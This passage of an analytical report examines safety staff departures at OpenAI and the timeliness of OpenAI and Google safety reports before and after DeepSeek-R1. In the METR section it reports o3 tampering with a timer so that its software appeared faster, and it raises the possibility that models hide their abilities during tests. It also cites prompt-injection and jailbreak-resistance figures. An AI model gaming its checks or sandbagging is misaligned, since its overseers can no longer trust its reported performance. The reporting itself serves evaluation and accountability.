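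John Schulman, another cofounder, left for Anthropic in August. The Decoder reported that he had been due to take over Leike's role. Schulman said he wanted to concentrate on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and to return to hands-on technical work. He denied that OpenAI had failed to support alignment research, writing in a post quoted by NBC DFW that its leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area".

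Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness, announced his departure on 23 October. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of the valuable work people do. Brundage's team had advised on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for such systems, and OpenAI disbanded it when he left. The team's economists moved under the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and the rest joined various teams. Brundage was also handing some projects to a new Mission Alignment team under Josh Achiam.

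Lilian Weng, the vice-president of research and safety, announced on 8 November that she would leave a week later, after seven years at OpenAI. News Minimalist's *OpenAI safety researcher Lilian Weng announces departure after seven years* reported that the company was working on a plan to replace her. Johannes Heidecke, who had been the safety lead for GPT-4o, succeeded her as head of safety systems.

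Richard Ngo, a governance researcher who had reported to Brundage, resigned on 13 November. Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with Brundage on policy and tests for dangerous capabilities, left at the end of the month. She told colleagues she no longer saw a place at OpenAI for her kind of work. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had worked on GPT-4, had also left by April 2025, when he criticised OpenAI for weakening its testing commitments.

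Ngo and the staff who left earlier all resigned before DeepSeek released even the preview of R1 on 20 November, so DeepSeek's reasoning models cannot have caused their departures.

### How many left

The best-known figure comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024. He said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that the number of people working on AGI safety had fallen within a few months from about 30 to about 16 by late August. He described the departures as uncoordinated, with people "individually giving up".

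Kokotajlo was no longer at the company when many of these people left, so he must have relied partly on former colleagues. He also had a strong opinion about what the losses meant. But Goldman named eight of those who left, besides Sutskever and Leike, and OpenAI did not offer a different figure in its reply, saying only that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

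The percentage depends heavily on who counts as safety staff. Kokotajlo counted people concerned with the long-term dangers of very powerful AI. Weng's Safety Systems team, which worked on the safety of OpenAI's products, had more than 80 members in November. If the two groups did not overlap and Safety Systems was about the same size in August, the 14 departures came from a combined staff of about 110, or 13%. This estimate is rough because it ignores departures from Safety Systems and anyone OpenAI hired during the year. Still, the "nearly half" of AGI safety staff who left were clearly a smaller share of everyone who worked on safety.

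Kokotajlo said that after OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, some of the researchers moved to other teams at the company where they could do similar work. Goldman described OpenAI as shifting towards products and commerce, and its recent hires included a finance chief and a product chief. But it also appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who studies AI security, to its board. In September, Kolter became chair of the safety committee and Altman left the committee.

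### Reasons given and reasons inferred

Leike complained about OpenAI's priorities. Brundage wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that he mainly wanted more freedom to publish and more independence from the industry. He also felt he had done much of what he set out to do. He accepted that a company may reasonably restrict what its staff publish, and he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's rules on this, but the limits had become too much for him. He still thought most people who could work at OpenAI should work there.

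Ngo wrote that he had "a lot of unanswered questions" about the previous twelve months, and that these had made it harder for him to trust that his work would benefit the world, according to Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*. DatacenterDynamics reported that he also said there was "no single main driver" of his decision to leave.

Lawfare concluded from the end of the Superalignment team that OpenAI had probably stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. Leike's complaint supports that conclusion, but Schulman's statement contradicts it. Kokotajlo suspected that many of the staff who left shared his belief that OpenAI was close to building AGI and was not ready for it. He also described a "chilling effect" on research about the risks, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff were gaining influence over what it published. Fortune connected Brundage's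 complaint with Altman's earlier rebuke of Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI.

People often soften their reasons when they leave an employer, so the harsher readings may be right. But hardly any of the public explanations concern safety reports. Krueger's call for better documentation comes closest, and she may have meant internal records as well as published ones. The complaints about publishing concern research papers. They are indirectly relevant to system cards, because outsiders depend more on the company's official reports if staff can publish less of their own research on risks.

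### Who worked on the system cards

Brundage wrote that the teams he led had started OpenAI's outside red-teaming programme and had driven "the first several OpenAI system cards". OpenAI later credited 42 people under system card and broader impacts analysis in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), and 55 system card contributors in the GPT-4o card of August 2024.

| Person | Role on GPT-4, March 2023 | Role on GPT-4o, August 2024 |
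|---|---|---|
| Krueger | System card co-lead | Not named |
| Brundage | System card | Leadership |
| Weng | System card | System card and leadership |
| Ngo | System card | Not named |
| Adler | System card | Not named |
| Campbell | Trust and safety policy | Not named |
| Leike | Alignment and model safety | Leadership |
| Schulman | Alignment and model safety | Leadership |
| Sutskever | General contribution | Leadership |

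Five of the nine had worked on the GPT-4 card, but of those five only Weng is listed as a contributor to the GPT-4o card. Leike and Sutskever are still in the credits three months after they left, so OpenAI did not simply drop people who had resigned. Krueger, Ngo, Adler and Campbell therefore probably had little or no part in the GPT-4o card.

Only six of the 42 people from the GPT-4 list are among the 55 contributors to the GPT-4o card. Another six, including Heidecke, had other safety roles on GPT-4o. At least nine of the 42 had left or resigned by mid-November 2024, but some of them, such as Brundage and Ngo, were still at OpenAI when the GPT-4o card came out. Departures therefore explain only part of the turnover. OpenAI was also growing and giving the work to new teams.

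Credits are imperfect evidence of who worked on a system card. They don't show how much each person did, and the GPT-4o list includes lawyers and communications staff. The heading in the GPT-4 credits also covers more than the system card. A senior person listed only under leadership may have reviewed the card and insisted on changes.

Goldman's August list of departures also includes Jonathan Uesato, a contributor to the GPT-4o card, and Todor Markov, who had worked on the model's safety. Patwardhan, the preparedness lead for GPT-4o, and Heidecke stayed through 2024. So did Sandhini Agarwal, one of the people at OpenAI who knew best how to produce a system card. She had co-led the GPT-4 card with Krueger and worked on the one for GPT-4o, and by early 2025 she chaired OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group.

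### Whether the losses weakened the reports

If departures were the main cause of OpenAI's lapses, its reports should have got worse as more people left.

| Launch in 2024 | Safety report | Departures before the launch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 13 May | 87 days late | Kokotajlo and a few others |
| o1-preview, 12 September | On launch day, with some scores for both versions | Sutskever, Leike, Krueger, Schulman and others |
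| o1, 5 December | On launch day, with severe-risk results from an earlier checkpoint | Brundage, Weng, Ngo and Campbell as well |

The departures don't explain the first two launches well. OpenAI hurried the GPT-4o tests before Sutskever, Leike or Krueger had resigned. Their departures could have delayed the model's system card, but Leike and Sutskever worked mainly on other problems, and Krueger seems to have had no role in the card. OpenAI published the o1-preview card on launch day, 35 days after the GPT-4o card, although it had just lost about 14 of its AGI safety researchers. Inexperience is not a good explanation for the late GPT-4o card if a largely new group could publish the next one on time.

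The departures are a more plausible explanation for the lapse in the o1 card, which was less clear than the September card about which version OpenAI had tested. Brundage and Weng had both left by the time o1 launched, Weng only 20 days earlier. An experienced reviewer might have noticed the problem and asked for a sentence clarifying which version was tested.

Brundage's departure would have been most likely to affect outside red-teaming, which his teams had built up, but outside testing of o1 went ahead. The confusion was mostly about OpenAI's own severe-risk tests, which were the Preparedness team's job. Weng's departure may matter more, because as head of safety systems she had some responsibility for those tests. Even so, Heidecke knew the work well, and the OpenAI employee who explained the o1 results blamed the number of cards the company had to write.

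Better evidence of a direct effect would come from inside OpenAI, such as a draft system card left unfinished after its editor resigned, or a test dropped because no remaining employee knew how to run it. A former employee came close to describing such a problem, telling Obsolete that information about safety procedures was so scattered that "I could never really tell what we had promised". When information is that scattered, a company depends on a few people to remember its commitments and can lose track of them when those people leave. But the employee's remark was not about any particular system card.

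Without evidence of that kind, a common cause seems more likely. If OpenAI's leaders put product launches first, researchers who disagreed would tend to leave, and those who stayed would have less time to write reports. Leike's complaint, the hurried GPT-4o tests and the employee's remark about workload all fit this explanation. Brundage described a similar pressure across the industry in his farewell essay, a month before the R1 preview. He argued that companies cut corners because they assume their rivals will and cannot check.

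Poor documentation could also have contributed to the departures. Krueger is the most plausible case, since she had co-led a system card and asked for better documentation when she left.

Google DeepMind had no publicly known exodus of safety staff in 2024, yet Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash without a model card that December, so a company can have documentation lapses without losing many safety staff. Anthropic hired both Leike and Schulman, though by February 2025 Schulman had moved to a startup founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, according to Fortune (2025). Neither man had specialised in system cards, so their move to Anthropic is little evidence of whether hiring OpenAI's safety staff would improve a rival's reports.

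Turnover at OpenAI continued after 2024, while its reports improved in some ways and worsened in others. Heidecke resigned in 2026 as OpenAI merged its safety and research teams, and Gizmodo remarked on how often the company's heads of safety leave. In a memo about the change, the chief research officer, Mark Chen, wrote that much faster model training and much shorter release cycles had made safety work harder to coordinate, according to WIRED. That October, OpenAI dismissed three more safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust" over sensitive information, ABC News reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers accused the company of putting corporate interests before safety.

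The departures of 2024 may have done their damage later, since a team that loses an experienced colleague can finish work already under way and struggle only with the next model. In early 2025, OpenAI again changed the management of its severe-risk tests. Candela gave up the Preparedness job around late March, after about eight months. OpenAI told Obsolete that it had divided the work among several teams and put all safety governance under Agarwal's group.

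## The releases of February to April 2025 on the same measures

OpenAI and Google made seven notable releases between R1's release and the end of April 2025, and four of them had documentation lapses. In the eight months before R1, the two companies also made seven notable releases, and at least six of those had lapses. The later lapses came closer together because the companies were releasing models faster, but a smaller share of the releases had lapses.

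### Deep research

OpenAI launched deep research in early February 2025, about two weeks after R1. Deep research is a ChatGPT feature that searches the web and writes a report on what it finds. It ran on an early version of o3, the successor to o1. OpenAI published the system card on 25 February, so the documentation lag was at most 24 days.

Subscribers had been using deep research for about three weeks before OpenAI published the *Deep Research System Card* (2025), and the public had good reason to want it sooner. OpenAI rated the model medium risk in all four categories, and it was the first OpenAI model to reach medium for cybersecurity. Several biology tests suggested that OpenAI's models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. A model with that ability would be rated too high for release unless safeguards lowered the rating.

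The card also reports how often the tool obeyed malicious instructions hidden in web pages, such as an instruction to recommend a particular website. Before OpenAI added protections, these attacks succeeded in 1.5% to 4% of text tests, depending on the attack, and in up to 18.5% of a small set of tests with images. Afterwards, the highest rates were 0.5% for text and 2.6% for images. Ordinary users needed these figures on the first day, for example a business deciding whether to let staff use the tool on confidential files.

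OpenAI wrote that it had finished its severe-risk tests and internal reviews before the launch, and did more testing before widening access to the feature. At first only subscribers to the $200 ChatGPT Pro plan could use it. Staged access is a better excuse for the late card here than it was for GPT-4o, which went to free users from the first day, but in both cases OpenAI could have published its launch results at once and added the later tests in a revised card. Lateness was this card's only serious fault, since its severe-risk results included the final launched model.

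### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025 and published a six-page model card about three weeks later.

This lapse was more serious than Google's earlier ones by one measure, how clearly the July 2023 White House commitments covered the model. Google had a case that they did not cover Gemini 2.0 Flash, but hardly any for 2.5 Pro, which it advertised as its most capable model and as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Nolan and Kahn thought the commitments almost certainly covered 2.5 Pro. A Google spokesperson replied that any suggestion the company had reneged on them was "inaccurate".

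Kevin Bankston, the policy adviser who had criticised Google's delay, called the card "meager" and pointed out that it lacked key results, such as those from attempts to get instructions for biological weapons out of the model. He thought this suggested that Google had launched the model before finishing its safety testing and still had not finished it in mid-April.

His other explanation, that Google was holding results back until a full release, seems more likely. Google's card for 2.0 Flash, published the same week, gave no severe-risk scores either, and the company had promised a fuller report only with the final version of the 2.5 models. But outsiders had little information. Google had given earlier Gemini models to the British government's testing institute, but did not say whether it had given this one to the British or American government testers.

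Bankston also worried, Kahn and Nolan reported, that a policy of one full report per model family might leave out versions Google later trained for special purposes, such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave quite differently from the original. The policy also meant that readers still had to wait for detailed results after the April card. When the card came out, Google was already offering the model widely to American college students, no longer just to a small group of testers.

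### GPT-4.1 and the frontier excuse

In mid-April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and said it would not publish a safety report. It explained that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because the company's reasoning models, including o3 and o4-mini, beat it on many benchmarks.

OpenAI's reason for skipping the GPT-4.1 report is defensible as a reading of its promises. GPT-4.1 probably fell outside all three definitions of scope, since it neither led the industry nor matched OpenAI's own best models. The reason is less convincing as a general rule, because OpenAI had not followed it two months earlier. OpenAI (2025) also described GPT-4.5 as "not a frontier model" in its system card, but still rated it for severe risks in all four categories. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest language model, which may explain the different treatment, but OpenAI's stated reason for skipping the GPT-4.1 report had nothing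 to do with size.

The GPT-4.5 card also shows why a weaker model may still need a report. GPT-4.5 scored below o1 on most of the severe-risk tests, so its capabilities were less worrying, but its safeguards were much easier to defeat. OpenAI used the StrongReject set of tricks to measure how safely each model answered when faced with the most effective tenth of the tricks for each request, where a perfect score is 1.

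| Model | Safety against the most effective tricks |
|---|---|
| o1 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o | 0.37 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.34 |

A strong model with good safeguards may be less useful to a criminal than a weaker one with poor safeguards. The o3 system card could not show how well GPT-4.1 resisted attempts to get around its safeguards, and capability benchmarks could not show whether it had crossed a risk threshold that GPT-4o had stayed below. OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, which it had rated borderline medium for persuasion.

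OpenAI later opened a Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page for results such as how often its models invent facts or produce harmful content. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*, the hub was a response to claims that the company did not take safety seriously. Keeping the page up to date could be an easy way for OpenAI to cover models that it thinks do not deserve a full card.

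### Three launches with a card on the day

OpenAI published system cards on launch day for o3-mini, for GPT-4.5, and jointly for o3 and o4-mini. These cards are evidence against a collapse in its reporting after R1.

The o3-mini card came out on 31 January 2025, 11 days after R1, and fixed the worst fault of the o1 card. In December, OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) had described its results as covering "the full family of o1 models", which left readers unsure which versions had been tested. For o3-mini, OpenAI (2025) named two checkpoints, one near-final and one launched, and said which tests used each. Human testers' attempts to make the model misbehave and two persuasion tests with human participants used the near-final checkpoint, and all other tests used the launched one. OpenAI described the difference between them as small improvements from late training and judged that the risk ratings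 still held.

The card is weaker evidence of how OpenAI behaved under pressure from R1 than its date suggests, because OpenAI had done part of the work before the race supposedly began. On 4 January, 16 days before R1's release, the near-final checkpoint was already in a public contest, run by the security company Gray Swan, in which people tried to break the model's safeguards. OpenAI still had to test the final checkpoint and finish the card, and it did both despite R1's release.

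OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February with a card that covers severe risks completely and includes a final round of automated tests on the launched model. OpenAI discloses in the card that it mostly reused difficult prompts that testers had written against o3-mini and deep research, instead of recruiting people to attack the model as it had for GPT-4o. The card is therefore based on less human testing than the GPT-4o card of the previous August. OpenAI argued that the reused prompts were still hard enough to be informative, and GPT-4.5 answered safely on only 51% of one set and 46% of the other. But prompts written to defeat one model can miss the weaknesses of another, and reusing them finds no new kinds of attack.

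For o3 and o4-mini, released on 16 April, OpenAI (2025) ran tests throughout training and repeated the automated ones on the versions it was about to launch. On 24 April it added a dated section on the models' reasoning to the online card. OpenAI had revised its Preparedness Framework the week of the release and dropped persuasion from the risks it tracked, so the o3 card has no rating in the one category where GPT-4o had come close to a concerning result. OpenAI announced the change, so the omission reflects a narrower policy more than incomplete reporting, but readers still can't compare o3's persuasion rating with GPT-4o's.

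### How long METR had

The main complaint about o3 was that testers had too little time with it. METR evaluated o3 and o4-mini over 15 days, using checkpoints earlier than the released models.

| Model | Release | METR's time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 6 days, or 14 including an early version |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | 15 days |

METR's access was short in 2025, but no shorter than before R1. OpenAI also gave METR some internal results for GPT-4.5 and o3 to help METR interpret its findings. METR published its reports on both models the day each was released, whereas its reports on GPT-4o and o1 had come out weeks or months after release.

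However, the same number of days of testing may provide less assurance than before. The final version of o1-preview solved 7.3% of OpenAI's professional-level hacking challenges within twelve attempts, while o3 solved 59%, so a rough estimate of o3's abilities left less margin for error.

Better models also misbehave in ways that take time to find. METR caught o3 cheating in about 1% of its task attempts. In one exercise, the model had to make software run faster, and in 5 of 24 experiments it successfully tampered with the program that measured the speed, sometimes by replacing the timer so that it showed an impossibly short run. Automated scoring would have recorded these as excellent results, so METR had to notice the cheating and count those attempts as failures to estimate the model's ability correctly. The finding also raised the possibility that a model might hide its abilities during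 a test, which METR could not rule out from the model's outputs alone.

### The Financial Times report

On 11 April 2025, five days before the o3 launch, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Staff and outside groups had recently had only days to test new models, whereas GPT-4, released in 2023, had been tested for six months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that some testers had less than a week and that one current tester called the change "reckless". According to the accounts, OpenAI was trying to stay ahead of Google, Meta and xAI.

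The newspaper reported that OpenAI had tested unfinished checkpoints, which the company defended as nearly identical to the final models. It also reported a complaint about fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a narrow subject. A skilled malicious user might do this to make a model better at, say, planning a biological attack. To measure how much this would help, a developer has to assemble a specialised dataset, train a copy of the model on it and have experts judge the results. OpenAI had promised such tests but, according to the report, had run them only on older, weaker models. The Decoder noted that OpenAI's o3-mini card gave a result of this kind for GPT-4o but for no newer model.

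For its tests of the newer models o3-mini and o3, OpenAI did use some extra training to produce research versions that would not refuse dangerous requests. This training exposes dangerous knowledge already in the model but adds none, so it addresses only part of the complaint.

OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI added that no agreed standard required fine-tuning, and that it followed best practice and disclosed its methods.

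The point about automation is plausible for some of the work. A computer can run thousands of multiple-choice questions or hacking challenges overnight, and the GPT-4.5 and o3 cards both describe a final round of automated tests before launch. But METR's experience with o1-preview showed that someone still has to read the failures and improve the setup. Automation also would not have helped much with judging whether o3 had cheated.

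Most of what the newspaper described had started before R1:

| Complaint | Before R1 | After R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Days of testing instead of months | GPT-4o in May 2024, about a week | o3, days for some testers |
| No specialised training on the newest models | o1 | o3-mini |
| Severe-risk tests on unfinished checkpoints | o1-preview and o1 | Mostly corrected by final tests on the released version |

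The schedule had therefore already shrunk from six months to a week by May 2024, eight months before R1. The report added that the short schedule continued in 2025 with a much more capable model. That is a legitimate worry, but it does not show that the schedule got shorter after R1.

The figures for GPT-4 and o3 may also measure different things. OpenAI had versions of o3 for months before the launch. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* describes December 2024 tests of an o3 preview, and deep research had run on another early version since February. The testers who had only a few days were probably working on late versions, after other people had worked on earlier ones. That earlier work only partly substitutes for testing the final model, since OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the public o3 differed from the December preview. The people who spoke to the newspaper were in a position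 to know whether the total effort had shrunk, and they thought it had.

### The two periods side by side

The same four kinds of lapse can be applied to both periods, with each count starting at first public access.

| Release | First public access | Safety report | Lag | Version behind the main results | Lapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 days | Versions with and without safety training | Late |
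| o1-preview and o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | Same day | 0 | Near-final, with some final scores | Version, mild |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | Same day | 0 | Earlier checkpoint for severe risks | Version |
| o1 pro | 5 December 2024 | None | | | Missing |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | About 6 December 2024 | None listed | | | Missing |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11 December 2024 | 15 April 2025 | 125 days | No severe-risk scores | Late and thin |
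| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 19 December 2024 | None listed | | | Missing |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | **20 January 2025** | | | | |
| o3-mini | 31 January 2025 | Same day | 0 | Mostly the released model | None |
| Deep research | Early February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | About 3 weeks | Released model | Late |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 5 February 2025 | 10 April 2025 or earlier | 64 days at most | Unclear | Probably late |
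| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | Same day | 0 | Released model | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late March 2025 | Mid-April 2025 | About 3 weeks | Key results missing | Late and thin |
| GPT-4.1 | Mid-April 2025 | None | | | Missing |
| o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | Same day | 0 | Launch candidates | None |

The list leaves out Google's older Gemini 1.5 family, as well as minor versions and most specialised products from both companies, and adding any one of these could change a percentage by several points. The Flash-Lite entry is a guess, because the date on Google's list may be that of an update. Google had published no card for the larger 2.0 Flash by then, so it would be surprising if the Flash-Lite card had been on time.

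Setting aside the mild case of o1-preview, six of the seven earlier releases had lapses (86%), compared with four of the seven later ones (57%). With so few releases, the fall could easily be due to chance. If ten of the 14 releases were picked at random, six or more would be among the first seven about 28% of the time. The figures give no sign that lapses became more common per release after R1.

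That conclusion depends partly on what counts, so it is worth trying other rules.

| Rule | Before R1 | After R1 |
|---|---|---|
| All lapses except o1-preview's | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| The same, without o1 pro | 5 of 6 | 4 of 7 |
| Only missing, late or thin reports | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| OpenAI alone | 3 of 4 | 2 of 5 |
| Google alone | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
| The rule kindest to the companies | 1 of 3 | 4 of 7 |

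The last rule leaves out pro modes and tests run on the wrong version, and it counts Google's models only from general availability. It is the only one of the six rules under which the share rises. That result depends on excluding each December 2024 lapse or dating it after R1. It also depends on exempting Gemini 2.5 Pro, the case that drew the most criticism, because Google still called the model a preview when its card appeared. Anyone who thinks Google broke its promise with 2.5 Pro cannot consistently use this rule.

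Google had a lapse with every listed model in both periods, so its record could not get worse on this measure. OpenAI's share of models with lapses fell because it published three cards on time that mostly described the models it released.

The impression that things got worse in 2025 still has a basis, because the period from R1's release to the end of April lasted only 100 days, compared with 252 days between the launch of GPT-4o and R1.

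| | Before R1 | After R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Releases per 30 days | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| Lapses per 30 days | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Lapses per release | 0.86 | 0.57 |

Readers of the technology press therefore came across new lapses about 70% more often than before, even though the average release was better documented. The public's total exposure to undocumented models may also have grown, and that matters more for safety than the documentation of the average release.

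The faster pace also began before R1. Five of the seven earlier releases came out between 5 and 19 December 2024, and all five had lapses. The averages for the earlier period don't show this because they also include a quiet summer and autumn. Releases in the spring of 2025 appear less frequent and better documented than those in that fortnight.

### Eighty-seven days against three weeks

GPT-4o's 87-day lag was about four times as long as the lag for deep research or Gemini 2.5 Pro, although those two became examples of how the race had damaged safety reporting. GPT-4o's lag is also longer on more lenient counts. OpenAI had put a scorecard with an overall risk rating on the GPT-4o launch page by 26 July, and stopping the count there gives about 74 days. Outside testing of the voice features lasted until late June, and starting the count then gives about six weeks, or twice the later lags.

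Comparing three lags proves little by itself, though, and an average of all the lags would leave out the worst cases, because a report that never appears has no lag. It is fairer to count the models that still had no report a given time after release.

| Time since first public access | Before R1 | After R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch day | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Two weeks | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| One month | 5 of 7 | 1 or 2 of 7 |

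GPT-4.1 certainly belongs in the last cell, since OpenAI did not intend to publish a report for it, but Flash-Lite's place there is doubtful. The companies were about as likely as before to launch a model without a report, but they usually published one sooner. Press criticism may have sped this up, at least in Google's case, because journalists had been asking about the 2.5 Pro model card for two weeks before it appeared.

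This method counts the wait as over once a company publishes any report, which makes Google look better than it should. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro left out the results outsiders most wanted, so in mid-April someone worried about biological weapons was still waiting for those results, with no date set for their release.

A day without a report also mattered more for some models than for others. Deep research was medium risk in four categories and approaching high in biology, while GPT-4o was borderline medium in one. But OpenAI gave GPT-4o to free users of ChatGPT and at first limited deep research to people paying $200 a month. Three weeks without a report on deep research may have been worse than twelve weeks without one on GPT-4o, though we can't tell from the length of the delays alone.

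## Whether DeepSeek-R1 caused the change

A week after DeepSeek released R1, Sam Altman praised the model in public and said that OpenAI would bring some of its releases forward. This is the most direct evidence that R1 affected OpenAI or Google. But Altman was talking about launch dates, and both companies had neglected their safety reports before R1 existed. R1 probably hurried some launches, but there is little evidence that it changed how either company treated the reports.

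### What the companies said about their rivals

In a post on 27 January 2025, Altman called R1 "an impressive model" for its price, said it was "invigorating to have a new competitor", and added "we will pull up some releases", according to The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*. DeepSeek's app had just become the most popular free app in Apple's App Store, so he was clearly responding to DeepSeek rather than Google.

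The rest of the post is milder. In the next sentence, quoted in Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better*, Altman wrote that OpenAI was "mostly" excited to continue its research roadmap. He did not name the releases he had in mind or mention safety testing. He also had an obvious reason to promise faster launches in a week when a rival was getting so much attention, so the promise may have been partly publicity.

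OpenAI released o3-mini four days after the post, but much of the work on it predated R1. Deep research is a better candidate for a hurried launch, because it came out in early February and its card followed about three weeks later. Bringing a launch forward can by itself increase the lag between launch and card. Only OpenAI knows what launch date it had planned, but if it was 15 February, with the card due on 25 February, then launching on 3 February would have raised the lag from 10 days to 22 even if the card still came out on time. R1 would then account for 12 of the 22 days, and OpenAI's ordinary habits for the other 10.

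According to Fortune, Google's public defence of Gemini 2.5 Pro was about its commitments and its own reporting schedule, neither of which has anything to do with a rival. Google was surely trying to keep pace with a competitor when it launched its most capable model in March 2025, but that competitor could have been OpenAI as easily as DeepSeek.

The third piece of evidence is a clause about rivals in OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under the full policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company must first confirm that a rival has released such a system. It must also judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly,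 and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

The clause refers only to "another frontier AI model developer". DeepSeek fits that description, but so do Meta and xAI. OpenAI was preparing for a future model. R1 probably could not have triggered the clause, which applies to models with High or Critical capability. OpenAI wrote in the same document that even its own most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks, and DeepSeek had claimed only that R1 was on a par with o1.

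The clause is also about safeguards, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or monitoring how people use it. It does not allow OpenAI to publish a system card late. If anything, it requires OpenAI to publish more, since the company would have to admit that it was lowering its requirements and share evidence that they were still stricter than the rival's.

Critics saw OpenAI's updated safety framework as a sign of where the industry was heading. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute says that "the race to the bottom is speeding up", and Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, says that competitive pressure governs the company's decisions. Neither mentions DeepSeek in the quoted remarks. They blame competition in general, which includes R1 but also the contest between OpenAI and Google that was under way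 when OpenAI launched GPT-4o.

OpenAI did loosen some of its rules in April. It had previously refused to release any model above medium risk, but the new policy allows it to release a High-capability model with sufficient safeguards. Goldman and Kahn also quote Steven Adler's objection that OpenAI no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. These changes came after R1 and are what we would expect if R1 had made OpenAI less cautious. But OpenAI expected its next models to cross the old limit, so it would have needed a new rule for them even without DeepSeek.

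### Precedents from 2024

The case that the 2025 lapses continued earlier practice is that nearly everything critics complained about early that year had happened at the same company a few months before. OpenAI published the deep research card late, as it had with GPT-4o. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card and then published a thin one, as it was still doing with Gemini 2.0 Flash. OpenAI published no report for GPT-4.1, and had published no separate one for o1 pro. Its explanations for GPT-4.1 and, later, for pro modes concerned which products need a report, and a company could give either explanation even if it had no rivals.

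OpenAI did not seem to think that its practice had changed. When it announced the April framework, it promised to "continue to publish our Preparedness findings with each frontier model release", and listed GPT-4o and deep research among the models for which it had already done so. Both of those cards came out weeks after the launch, so OpenAI was using "with" loosely, and its practice had been that loose since August 2024 at the latest.

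The earlier lapses show that R1 was not necessary for lapses of this kind, but it could still have contributed to those in 2025, because the same conduct can have different causes at different times. For example, GPT-4o's system card was late partly because OpenAI was still testing the voice features, while deep research's may have been late because OpenAI moved the launch.

A better reply to the continuity argument is that OpenAI might have improved if R1 had not appeared, but any steady improvement had stopped before R1. The company had promised its testers more time after GPT-4o, and it published the o1-preview card on launch day. If that improvement would have continued without R1, every card in early 2025 might have been on time, and R1 would have caused the lapses that year. But the lapses with o1 and o1 pro came in December 2024, more than six weeks before R1.

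### What a comparison of two periods can show

Comparing the periods before and after R1 can show whether something changed around that date. To show that R1 caused the change, one would also have to know what OpenAI and Google would have done without it. Nobody can observe that, but there are two common ways to estimate it.

One way to test whether R1 caused the change is to extend the earlier trend. Suppose a company has one lapse in the first quarter of a year, two in the second, three in the third and four in the fourth. A rival releases a famous model on New Year's Day, and the company has five lapses in the following quarter. Five is double the earlier average of 2.5, but it only continues the earlier rise of one per quarter. This method works only with a reasonably smooth record, and the record here is too uneven to fit a sensible trend line, with one launch in May 2024, another in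 September and five within a fortnight in December.

The other way to test whether R1 caused the change is to look at similar companies that it did not affect. If their reports got worse too, R1 was probably not the cause. No such group exists, because R1 was front-page news and every large developer had to think about it in the same week.

The small number of releases limits both methods. The share of releases with lapses fell after R1, but that doesn't settle the matter in the companies' favour. If R1 had raised the chance of a lapse from 60% to 80% per release, with seven releases in each period, there would still be about a 29% chance that the later period showed no more lapses than the earlier one. The comparison can make a very large effect look unlikely, but it could easily miss a moderate one.

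It also assumes that pressure from DeepSeek began on 20 January 2025, but DeepSeek had opened its preview of R1 to the public two months earlier. Using the preview as the starting date changes the result completely.

| Start of the pressure | Releases with lapses before | Releases with lapses after |
|---|---|---|
| R1, 20 January 2025 | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| R1-Lite-Preview, 20 November 2024 | 1 of 2 | 9 of 12 |

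With the earlier date, the share rises from 50% to 75%. (Both rows leave out o1-preview's mild lapse. Counting it would make the share in the second row fall as well, from 2 of 2.) Someone could therefore blame DeepSeek by choosing the earlier date, but the argument would depend on just two releases from before that date. Even if companies had lapses with 75% of their releases throughout, there would be a 44% chance of finding at most one lapse among any two releases.

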